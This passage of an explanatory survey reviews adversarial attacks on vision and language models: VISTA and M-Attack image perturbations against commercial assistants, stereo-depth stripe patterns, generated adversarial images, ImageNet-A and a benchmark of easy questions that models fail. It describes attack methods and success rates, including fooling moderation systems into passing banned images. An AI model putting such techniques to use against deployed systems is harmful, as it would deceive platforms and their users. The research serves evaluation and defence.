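VISTA, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy introduced in October 2026, tries to put the changes where they will have the most effect. It covers parts of the source image with grey squares, asks a model to describe what remains, and records which parts affect the descriptions most. The search on open encoders then concentrates on those parts.

One version of VISTA puts these questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the attacker's own computer, so it never queries the commercial model while building the image. It succeeded on 93% of 100 images against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other version sends the commercial model 121 queries per image, and it succeeded on 97%, 85% and 70% against the same three models. The queries cost between $0.15 and $0.21 per image, and the process took about nine minutes, compared with about one minute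 for M-Attack.

For GPT-5 and Gemini, the extra work gained almost nothing. The original M-Attack scored 96% and 81% in the same test, and with only 100 images, the differences from VISTA's scores are too small to mean much. The models' descriptions of M-Attack's images also matched the target in more detail. On GPT-5, 63% of them contained at least two of the target's three keywords, compared with 39% for the version of VISTA that queried GPT-5.

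VISTA improved on M-Attack mainly on Claude, where its success rate was 70%, compared with 9% for M-Attack. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed VISTA's probing step, its success rate on Claude fell to 19%.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted attack better than small GPT-4.1 models. The paper's attack succeeded on 73% of attempts against GPT-4.1-nano and 72% against GPT-4.1-mini, but only 35% against GPT-5-nano and 50% against GPT-5-mini. Three older attacks also did worse on the GPT-5 models.

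That test differs from the others in ways that limit what it can show about images. Ren and colleagues gave each model a picture with its caption and asked whether the two matched. They changed pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 but also replaced one word of the caption. In their experiments on open models, text changes usually transferred better to other models than image changes did. The attacker could use any replacement word, so some new captions may no longer have described the picture, and a model that reported a mismatch would then have been right. The trend was also uneven, since the attack succeeded on 56% of attempts against the later GPT-5.4 and 45% against GPT-5.5.

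Sun, Wang and colleagues (*DarkLLM*, 2026) altered only the images and also saw a drop. M-Attack succeeded on 89% of images against GPT-4.1 and 63% against GPT-5-mini. But the full GPT-5 model was no harder to fool than its predecessors. The table shows results for the original M-Attack from three papers, all with a limit of 16.

| Model | M-Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | Sun and colleagues |
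| GPT-4.1 | 89% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 96% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 98% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | Sun and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
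| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | Zhao and colleagues |

The papers used different images and judges, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the results show no general improvement in newer models. GPT-6 Astra resists M-Attack much better than GPT-5 did, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 is far easier to fool than Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. One possible explanation, which outsiders cannot check, is that a model's resistance depends on how closely its hidden encoder resembles the open ones. That resemblance can increase or decrease when a company replaces the encoder.

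Step-by-step reasoning has not reliably protected models either. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's o3, an older model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which o3 marked the centre of an image as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

Sun and colleagues also showed that an attacker does not need to run a new search for every image. They trained a generator, DarkLLM, that turns a written instruction into a perturbation. It succeeded on 59% of images against GPT-5-mini, close to M-Attack's 63%. Training used eight H200 data-centre processors but only has to be done once.

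### What counts as a success

A similarity score of 0.3 is a low bar. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy rescored the version of VISTA that queries its target under stricter thresholds:

| Minimum similarity | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Verdicts at the low threshold agree with human judgments about the general subject. Three people read 300 descriptions of VISTA images without seeing the judge model's verdicts, and decided whether each one matched the target. By majority vote, 77.7% did, compared with 79.3% according to the judge. The attacker can therefore usually replace the main subject of the description, but has much less control over the details. In the keyword results, M-Attack-V2 likewise succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, but only 20% of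 the descriptions contained every keyword.

Even a perfect match would show only that the model described a picture wrongly. These success rates do not measure whether a model gave dangerous instructions, approved a prohibited image or acted against its user's wishes. An attacker who only wants a model to describe a dog can upload a photograph of a dog, so altering an image becomes useful when a person will also look at it and the attacker gains if the person and the model disagree. For example, someone might want a moderation system to classify a banned picture as harmless while human viewers still see the original. To measure that risk, a tester would have to attack the whole moderation system, including any other checks it makes and any penalty for failed uploads.

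### Simple image processing

Compressing or resizing images before a model receives them, which happens to many pictures online anyway, does little to protect the model from the perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied several treatments, including these two, to 50 VISTA images and sent them to GPT-5. The attack succeeded on 94% of the untreated images, 90% to 96% of the JPEG-compressed images, depending on the quality setting, and 94% to 96% of the resized images.

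Blurring the altered images reduced the attack's success more than adding random noise did. Success fell to 68% when the researchers added noise, 64% when they replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and 56% when they used the average.

Zhao and colleagues tested a stronger defence, diffusion purification, which adds noise to the image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. They tested it only on older models. A mild setting reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate from 99% to 72% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 20% on Claude 3.7. A strong setting reduced them to 7% and 6%, but at that strength the process comes close to generating a new picture. Because purification discards fine detail, it could also make the models worse at reading ordinary images.

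In both sets of tests, the researchers made the adversarial images without accounting for the treatment, so these figures probably overstate how well it would protect against an adaptive attack.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 VISTA images by hand through the companies' ordinary websites, which process images in unknown ways, and reported a 92% success rate. They selected the images for this test, so the figure does not estimate the success rate for typical images, but it shows that the attack can survive the websites' processing.

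### Patterns in front of a camera

All of these attacks assume that the attacker supplies the image file and can set every pixel in it. Someone who wants to mislead a robot or a vehicle usually controls only an object in front of the camera. Distance, lighting and viewing angle then change the pixels, and a faint perturbation may be lost.

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida described striped patterns that mislead stereo depth estimation, in which a machine judges distance from two cameras mounted side by side. The machine finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways from one to the other. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

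Z = f × B / d

Z is the distance to the point, f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres, a point 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

Repeated patterns have long been a problem for this method because the stripes look much alike, and the machine may match the wrong pair. If the stripes are four pixels apart in the picture, an error of one stripe changes the measured shift from 12 pixels to 16 or 8. The machine places the surface at 7.5 or 15 metres instead of 10.

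Stripes are common on walls, clothes and vehicles and do not look suspicious, so an attacker does not need to hide such a pattern. The correct answer also does not depend on how people judge the picture, because anyone can measure the true distance with a tape.

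## The bird-or-bicycle contest and images generated from scratch

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker starts from a particular picture and may change each pixel only slightly. In September 2018, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest without either restriction. Attackers could submit any image that people agreed was a bird, or agreed was a bicycle. They would win if the defender's classifier confidently gave the other answer.

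### Why the contest had no norm bound

Brown and colleagues dropped the bound on pixel changes because classifiers could be fooled in other ways. Attackers could rotate or shift a photograph, or use guess-and-check, trying pictures that seemed likely to be misclassified. A classifier that withstood small changes to every pixel could still fail when an attacker rotated the picture slightly.

They also calculated how small a share of possible images the usual bound covers. With ε = 16, each pixel can take at most 32 of its 256 values, or one-eighth of them. A 229 × 229 image has 52,441 pixels, so at most (1/8)^52,441 of all possible images lie within the bound around a given photograph. This share is a poor measure of danger because almost all possible images are meaningless noise. But practically any new photograph of a bird also lies outside the bound, and an attacker can easily take one.

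The goal was a classifier that makes no confident mistakes. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that infers its owner wants to text someone a private message. The assistant can ask if it is unsure of the name, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to the wrong person.

### The proposed rules

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The only classes are birds and bicycles, and ambiguous pictures don't count | Disputes about the right answer |
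| A defence may abstain instead of answering | Losses caused only by a forced guess |
| A defence must reach 80% accuracy on a private set of clean pictures | Winning by abstaining on everything |
| Attackers get the source code and the trained model | Winning because the method is secret |
| Human judges must agree unanimously on what a picture shows | Attackers winning with trick pictures |
| One confident mistake breaks a defence | A high average score that hides a repeatable error |
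| A new defence must withstand all earlier adversarial submissions | Entering a defence with a known weakness |
| A defence wins only after 90 unbroken days with a bounty on it | Rewarding a defence that nobody has seriously attacked |

The detailed proposal set stricter requirements for clean pictures than the table suggests. A defence had to be right on every clean picture it answered and could abstain on no more than 20% of them.

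Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart and ordinary classifiers already do so perfectly on clean test images. The task is still too hard for a hand-written program that doesn't use machine learning. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, explained that they wanted to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders. Images such as a bird riding a bicycle or an aerial view of a park would therefore not count. Attackers could take photographs, edit them, build scenes in 3D software or use an image generator.

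At least three people would judge each picture, and all of them had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. "Definitely" meant that they expected no other judge to disagree. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Photorealistic renderings were allowed, but paintings and toys were not. These conditions made the contest narrower than its name suggests, since an attacker could not submit a bird half hidden by a branch, even if everybody would recognise it.

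The prize money was split equally between defenders and attackers. A review board would choose promising defences and put a small bounty on each, and teams could also fund a bounty on their own defence. Each team could submit only ten attacks a day, because people had to judge every one.

### Could a defence win by abstaining?

A defender could build a model that classifies typical photographs of birds and bicycles and abstains on anything unusual, which might include nearly everything an attacker would send.

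Under the rules set out by Brown and colleagues, a defence could abstain on all adversarial inputs, and defenders could choose any method for deciding when to abstain. The accuracy requirement applied only to the clean pictures, which the organisers kept private so that nobody could build a model to answer on those pictures alone. A team might still have learned something about the private set by entering many defences and comparing the results, so the organisers reserved the right to run further tests.

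Winning this way would have been hard because the model must detect unusual pictures, and an attacker with full access to it can search for a picture of a bicycle that it classifies as a typical bird. Adaptive attacks had already broken many such detectors, so one that withstood attacks for 90 days would have been an advance, even if it was paired with an ordinary classifier.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of what the contest would have measured. Defenders were not penalised for abstaining, except on the clean set, so a model that recognised birds from odd angles would have scored no better than one that abstained on those images. That difference matters a great deal for a self-driving car, which cannot stop whenever it detects something unfamiliar.

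### The warm-up and what became of the contest

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The spatial attack tried a grid of rotations and shifts. SPSA, a pixel attack, estimated the gradient from the model's outputs. The Boundary attack used only the model's decisions and moved the image along the border between the two classes. The organisers used 1,000 test images for each of the first two attacks and 100 for the Boundary attack.

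| Model | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

"Common corruptions" are ordinary kinds of image damage, such as blur, that no attacker has chosen. Every figure is accuracy at 80% coverage, where coverage is the share of images the model answers. A score of 100% therefore means that the model made no confident mistakes, though it may have abstained on some images. This makes a high score easier to achieve than high robust accuracy on RobustBench, where a model must label every image.

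The ImageNet network did well against rotations and shifts but failed almost completely against both pixel attacks. On a second dataset, adversarial training with PGD raised a small network's score against SPSA from 0% to 19.6%, but the network still scored 0% against the other two attacks.

Even a perfect score in the warm-up was weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues showed that a defender could stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the model's outputs to exactly 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the border that the Boundary attack followed, and the rounding left SPSA with no gradient to estimate. Earlier that year, Athalye and colleagues had broken published defences that relied on similar effects. This defence did not stop the spatial attack, which tried every position on its grid.

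After Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers announced that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest, but they do not appear to have launched it. No defence seems to have faced the 90-day test, so the contest produced no evidence about whether the best warm-up entries could withstand an unrestricted attacker.

### Searching a generator for mistakes

A few months before the contest was announced, Song and colleagues automated the search for realistic images that people and a classifier label differently. They searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce, because almost all possible images look unrealistic.

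Their generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It turns a list of random numbers, z, and a class label, y, into a picture g(z, y). A second network is trained alongside it to tell the generated pictures from real ones, which makes the generator's pictures more realistic. The possible values of z make up the latent space, and a small change in z can alter the shape or slant of a whole digit.

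To find a picture of a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8, the attacker fixes y at 3 and searches for a z that minimises

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

- L₀ is low when the classifier under attack confidently answers 8.
- L₁ penalises moving z too far from a random starting point. Without it, the search might find the same picture every time.
- L₂ is low when a separate classifier, trained along with the generator, still recognises a 3.
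- λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

The search follows gradients from the classifier's output back to z, so it needs white-box access to the classifier. Song and colleagues explain its success much as Goodfellow and colleagues explained pixel attacks, as the result of small changes adding up, but here the changes are to the numbers in z instead of to pixels.

The separate classifier can also be wrong, so L₂ does not guarantee that the picture shows a 3. Song and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers decide by majority vote. They tested the method on MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces sorted by gender (CelebA), and avoided CIFAR-10 because workers would have found its labels more ambiguous.

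### Results against certified defences

Two of the MNIST classifiers had mathematical guarantees. For the stronger one, the proof showed that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of each digit that fooled this classifier, and the crowdworkers saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them.

| Defence | Data | Success of perturbation attacks | Success of generated images |
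|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker certified defence | MNIST | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Stronger certified defence | MNIST | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The proofs were still correct, because they covered only small changes to existing images. The two success columns also measure different things, because a perturbation attack has to work on a given test image, while the generator can start from any z. In the first two rows, every generated picture had already fooled the classifier, so the success rate is the share that people accepted as valid. It was much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3% for the two certified defences.

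An attacker could also have defeated the certified defences by raising ε, but the changes would have been easier to see. Song and colleagues increased ε until PGD succeeded about as often as their own method, then showed people an adversarial picture beside a real one and asked which was artificial. For attacks on the weaker certified defence, people identified the PGD picture 92.9% of the time and the generated one 76.8% of the time. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than the PGD ones, but people still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

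The generated images transferred only moderately well to other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on valid images made to fool Mądry and colleagues' network. Those classifiers labelled 77.1% to 95.1% of the images correctly, or 63.0% to 84.9% when the search also added small pixel changes.

### Diffusion models

GANs produced convincing digits and faces, but recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which can generate detailed, photorealistic images of almost anything. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, usually following a text description. An attacker can steer each step towards an image that the classifier will get wrong.

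Collins, French and colleagues (2025) found in *NatADiff* that steering with the classifier's gradient alone often amounted to an ordinary perturbation. The picture was almost the same as one made without steering, apart from a small change that fooled the classifier. Their method also pulls the picture towards a description that names both the true class and the wrong one. This is meant to add visual cues that many classifiers wrongly rely on, as when a model relies on water to identify a shark and mislabels one lying on sand.

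The resulting images transferred to other classifiers much better than pixel changes did. Collins and colleagues computed them on one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on nine, including ResNet-50. The attack succeeded on 68.2% of images on average, compared with 18.4% for AutoAttack. Against an adversarially trained ResNet, it succeeded on 65.3%. Each image took about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, so a set of 2,000 took more than two days.

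These rates count every misclassified image as a success, but if a picture shows both classes, or neither, the classifier's answer may not be a mistake. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible flaws inflated the success rate for images made to fool their largest classifier into predicting a randomly chosen wrong class. Brown and colleagues' judges would have rejected any picture that contained both a bird and a bicycle, which is the kind of mixture this method encourages.

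Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, instead keep the subject fixed and vary the scene. They start with a few photographs of one object, such as a particular corgi, and adapt a diffusion model to generate it in new poses and places. Their attack draws images from the distribution

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x)

The first factor, p_vic, is high when the classifier gives an image the wrong label that the attacker chose. The second, p_dis, is high when the image resembles the original. If p_dis covers only one photograph, very few images score well on both. Widening p_dis to cover every view of the corgi gives the attacker many more images to choose from.

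Zhang and colleagues say that, in a small batch, a person could pick out the images that still show the right object. They needed too many images for that, so a program selected them using the classifier's own outputs. When several images were otherwise tied, one version of the program chose those with a lower probability for the wrong class, because very high probabilities often meant that the picture looked less like the original object.

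Memory also limits these attacks, because many of them calculate gradients back through every denoising step and so need more memory as the number of steps grows. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by reconstructing earlier steps when needed instead of storing them. It also changes only an image's broad structure, not its fine detail, to help the attack transfer.

### Attacks that query the classifier

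*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a diffusion attack that needs neither the target's gradients nor a substitute model. The attack adds noise to a photograph, then removes it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, it tries small changes to the latent values and uses the classifier's output probabilities to choose which way to move them. Each of these six rounds uses up to 120 queries, so the attack makes at most 720 queries per image.

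Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Maximum queries per image | Average accuracy of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% |
| Strongest transfer attack tested | 0 | 17.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 360 | 21.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 720 | 12.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, also steering towards the likeliest wrong class | 725 | 6.1% |

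Adversarial training gave little protection. Four adversarially trained classifiers averaged 83.2% accuracy on clean images and 9.6% after 720 queries per image.

The attack needs the classifier's probabilities, which a deployed system may not reveal. Chen and colleagues tested an older method that sees only the final label. It left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. The older method got weaker with more queries because they moved the pictures very close to the border between two classes, and saving the pictures as ordinary image files pushed many of them back across it. The new attack reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 10.3% with 720 queries.

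These accuracy figures do not show how many of the altered pictures still match their original labels. Chen and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole collection of images with a reference collection, so a good FID does not establish that any particular picture still shows the right object. The strongest version of the attack had a worse FID than the basic one, and they warn that steering towards another class can change what a picture shows.

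### What human checking costs

Song and colleagues' results show how much a human check can matter. If they had counted every misclassified image, as Collins and colleagues did, their success rate against both certified defences would have been 100%. The crowdworkers' votes lowered it to 86.6% and 88.8%, even though the task was only to read digits. The check required 100,000 human judgments, with five workers judging each of 10,000 pictures per defence, while a perturbation benchmark such as RobustBench requires none.

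People can judge whether a picture looks altered, as well as whether its label is right. *SCOOTER* reports a study in which 346 people rated real photographs and images produced by six attacks, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models. The researchers set a maximum gap of 0.2 points between real and altered images, and all six attacks failed the test. The closest was AdvPP, a diffusion attack whose images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs shown alongside them.

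AdvPP fooled the classifier on 8.1% of images. A recolouring attack called NCF fooled it on 92.2%, but people found its images the most obviously altered, with an average score of −1.69. The classifier was adversarially trained, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary model.

Automatic quality scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order. NCF had the best combined score and also did best on a metric closely related to FID. A good FID in a paper on diffusion attacks is therefore weak evidence that people would mistake the images for real photographs.

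The researchers put the cost of one such study at about £215 ($293) for 50 usable participants, each rating 100 images plus a few attention checks. They had to invite between 85 and 102 people for each diffusion attack because many failed the screening tests for colour vision, comprehension or attention. GPT-4o could rate all 2,966 images from a fully successful attack for about $4.90. It correctly flagged about 90% of the recoloured images but only 29% of AdvPP's, which people also found hardest to spot.

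## Unaltered inputs that models get wrong

Gilmer and colleagues described the test set attack, a search for ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. It requires only the model's answers, with no gradients or image generator. Most of the effort goes into checking that the failures are real.

### How ImageNet-A was built

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used this method in 2019 to build ImageNet-A, the collection described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and avoided those that people might reasonably confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so that a classifier's mistakes would be serious ones, such as labeling a Persian cat as a candle.

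They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, using the labels that users had given them, and then narrowed them down:

1. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified ten crops of each photograph. If any crop got the right label, the researchers discarded the photograph.
2. They also discarded it if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
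3. They kept at most 15 photographs of each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, so that a few common errors would not dominate.
4. They looked through the rest and picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, then reduced these to 1,452 by limiting repeated confusions. From those they picked 80, though they could have found hundreds more with more time. The finished collection, including other subjects, has 7,500 photographs.

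Ordinary classifiers usually classify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs correctly in the 200 classes that ImageNet-A covers. On ImageNet-A, the network DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the photographs, got 2.16% right. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

### Why other networks failed too

Only the two filtering networks were certain to fail on these photographs. If two classifiers each mislabel 10% of photographs and their errors are independent, the second should correctly label 90% of the photographs the first gets wrong. However, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch labeled only 2.17% of the filtered photographs correctly, and AlexNet, a much older design, scored 1.77%. The best network in the original tests, DeiT-base, reached 28.2%.

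Hendrycks and colleagues attributed this transfer to weaknesses the networks share. Training teaches a network to link the whole picture with a label, so it may learn to rely on the background. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also relied heavily on colour and texture, and applied some labels too broadly, classifying tricycles as bicycles. This explanation comes from looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, so it is less certain than the transfer.

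The errors were also hard to correct with more training. Training a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its accuracy on the other 20%. Starting with roughly ten times as much labelled data raised accuracy only to 11.41%.

Failures do not always transfer this well. The same paper cites earlier work in which text examples that fooled the language model BERT did not reliably fool a weaker one, GPT-1.

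### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent image models have almost solved ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of image encoders from Meta and compared them with an earlier family, SigLIP2. Both families learn from billions of images paired with text. They classify an image by finding the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's, without training on ImageNet's labels.

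| Size of image encoder | SigLIP2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | 55.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.3 billion parameters | 84.3% | 89.0% |
| Largest tested (1.1 and 1.9 billion) | 90.5% | 92.6% |

The larger encoders also received pictures at a higher resolution, so size may not explain the whole improvement. Newer models do not always score higher. *IronViT* (2026) reports 82.0% and 79.9% for its two encoders, compared with 90.2% for the 0.3-billion-parameter Perception Encoder in the same test.

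A model that handles these photographs well can still fail when pixels are perturbed. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), a small CLIP model scored 50.1% on ImageNet-A and 0% once the researchers added perturbations. Further training on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its ImageNet-A score to 36.6%. Adversarial training did not help a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where it scored 1.68%, slightly below the undefended version.

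A score of 92.6% means that the largest Perception Encoder correctly classifies most of the images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The score does not show how many errors a new search aimed at the Perception Encoder would find.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) ran a search of this kind against recent language models. They wrote new questions that should be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

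The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names, word order or layout while testing the same skill. By then the panel had grown to seven models, and at least one had to get each variant wrong.

Four people attempted each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. That left 251 families, each made up of a question and its variants. A further audit removed 115 families for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. Such audits matter because a search for questions that models get wrong will also pick up questions whose official answer is wrong. The researchers then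 dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

People sometimes got the "easy" questions wrong. On the original questions that survived, individuals were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. Several models scored higher on a single attempt. The researchers did not test whether people could answer every variant correctly, or do so repeatedly.

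Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The table shows the top five and three others.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on four attempts at the same question | Right on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
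| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column is the strictest measure because the model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 85.8% on it. Refusals count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points.

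To calculate these figures, Kelly and colleagues took the number of correct answers, c, out of six and worked out the chance that four answers drawn at random would all be correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question scores 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, and 1/15 if four are. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so one wrong answer among the 24 reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

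### Why repetition matters

Many uses require a model to be right every time. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of answering all ten variants of a question correctly is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

Real errors are not independent, because some questions are harder for a model than others. At one extreme, a model might always fail on the same three questions in every hundred and get the rest right. If each question were asked ten times and counted as correct only when all ten answers were right, the model would still score 97%. At the other extreme, every attempt carries the same 3% risk of error, and the score would fall to about 74%.

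Gemini 4 Carbon's results fall between these extremes. It answered correctly on 95.6% of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would get all four attempts at the same question right 83.5% of the time, and all 16 attempts in a family right 48.7% of the time. The measured figures were 93.8% and 80.5%. Most of the difference arises because the model tended to get repeats of the same question either all right or all wrong.

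Errors on different variants were much less closely linked. If success on each question in a family were independent of success on the others, Gemini 4 Carbon's 93.8% success rate on single questions would give 0.938^4, or 77.4%, for whole families, only slightly below the measured 80.5%. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. A tester looking for errors will therefore usually learn more from changing a question slightly than from asking it again.

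Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models usually have the ability to do these tasks but use it inconsistently. They point out that nearly every model got at least one of 16 attempts right in almost every family. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model guessing among four equally likely answers would be right at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. Better evidence for their view is that most failures affected only one question in a family.

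Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. The 18 models failed on 78 of 108 attempts at that question, but on only 11 attempts at the other three combined. Using a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer errors than if the models' mistakes were independent.

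### Mostly errors of perception

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, although only 58% of the questions included one. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23%. Another 8% came from answering a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed a key detail. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors and people only spot-checked the results, but the share of visual errors was similar, at 72%, when Gemini 4 Carbon classified them.

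More reasoning helped much less with images than with mathematics and other rule-based tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on all 16 attempts rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions in the original set, before the researchers removed those that people found hard.

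*AdaLoop* (2026) tested models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the main set and 80.6% on a second set drawn from a different distribution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%.

### Does the filter make comparisons unfair?

A test built from one model's mistakes makes that model look worse than others. The two ResNet-50 networks used to filter ImageNet-A would score zero on it because it keeps only photographs they got wrong, even if another network made just as many mistakes on different photographs. A network similar to those two is also likely to score lower than one with a very different design. DeiT-base may therefore outscore ResNet-50 partly because it makes different mistakes, as well as because it makes fewer.

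Selecting questions that models get wrong lowers all models' scores at first. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded every question that leading models could answer in its designers' tests. The University of Sydney (2026) says this is why the exam's first results differed so much from those of other benchmarks.

Selecting inputs that certain models get wrong biases a test against those models, so one remedy is to leave them out of the comparison. On ImageNet-A, networks that had no part in the filtering still scored around 2%, so the photographs exposed weaknesses shared well beyond the two networks used to filter them. For Humanity's First Exam, 16 of the 18 models in the main results were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

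The exam's filter was also milder, because a question qualified if one model on the panel failed once. GPT-5.5 was on the panel and still got 84.5% of single attempts right, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on it, got 87.2%. The gap was larger between Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8, which helped filter the variants, got 71.3%, and Claude Opus 5 got 81.3%. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the filter from ordinary progress between versions.

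Using newer models does not fully remove the bias if they share their predecessors' weaknesses. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. It may therefore have captured more of the mistakes typical of Google's and Anthropic's models, which would favour OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places.

Kelly and colleagues also reply that the exam was never meant to be a representative sample of everyday questions. It shows that leading models still make simple mistakes, but a 3% error rate on the exam does not imply a 3% error rate in ordinary use. They recommend adding new tasks as models improve. Google launched the exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

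## Legal moves that beat superhuman Go programs

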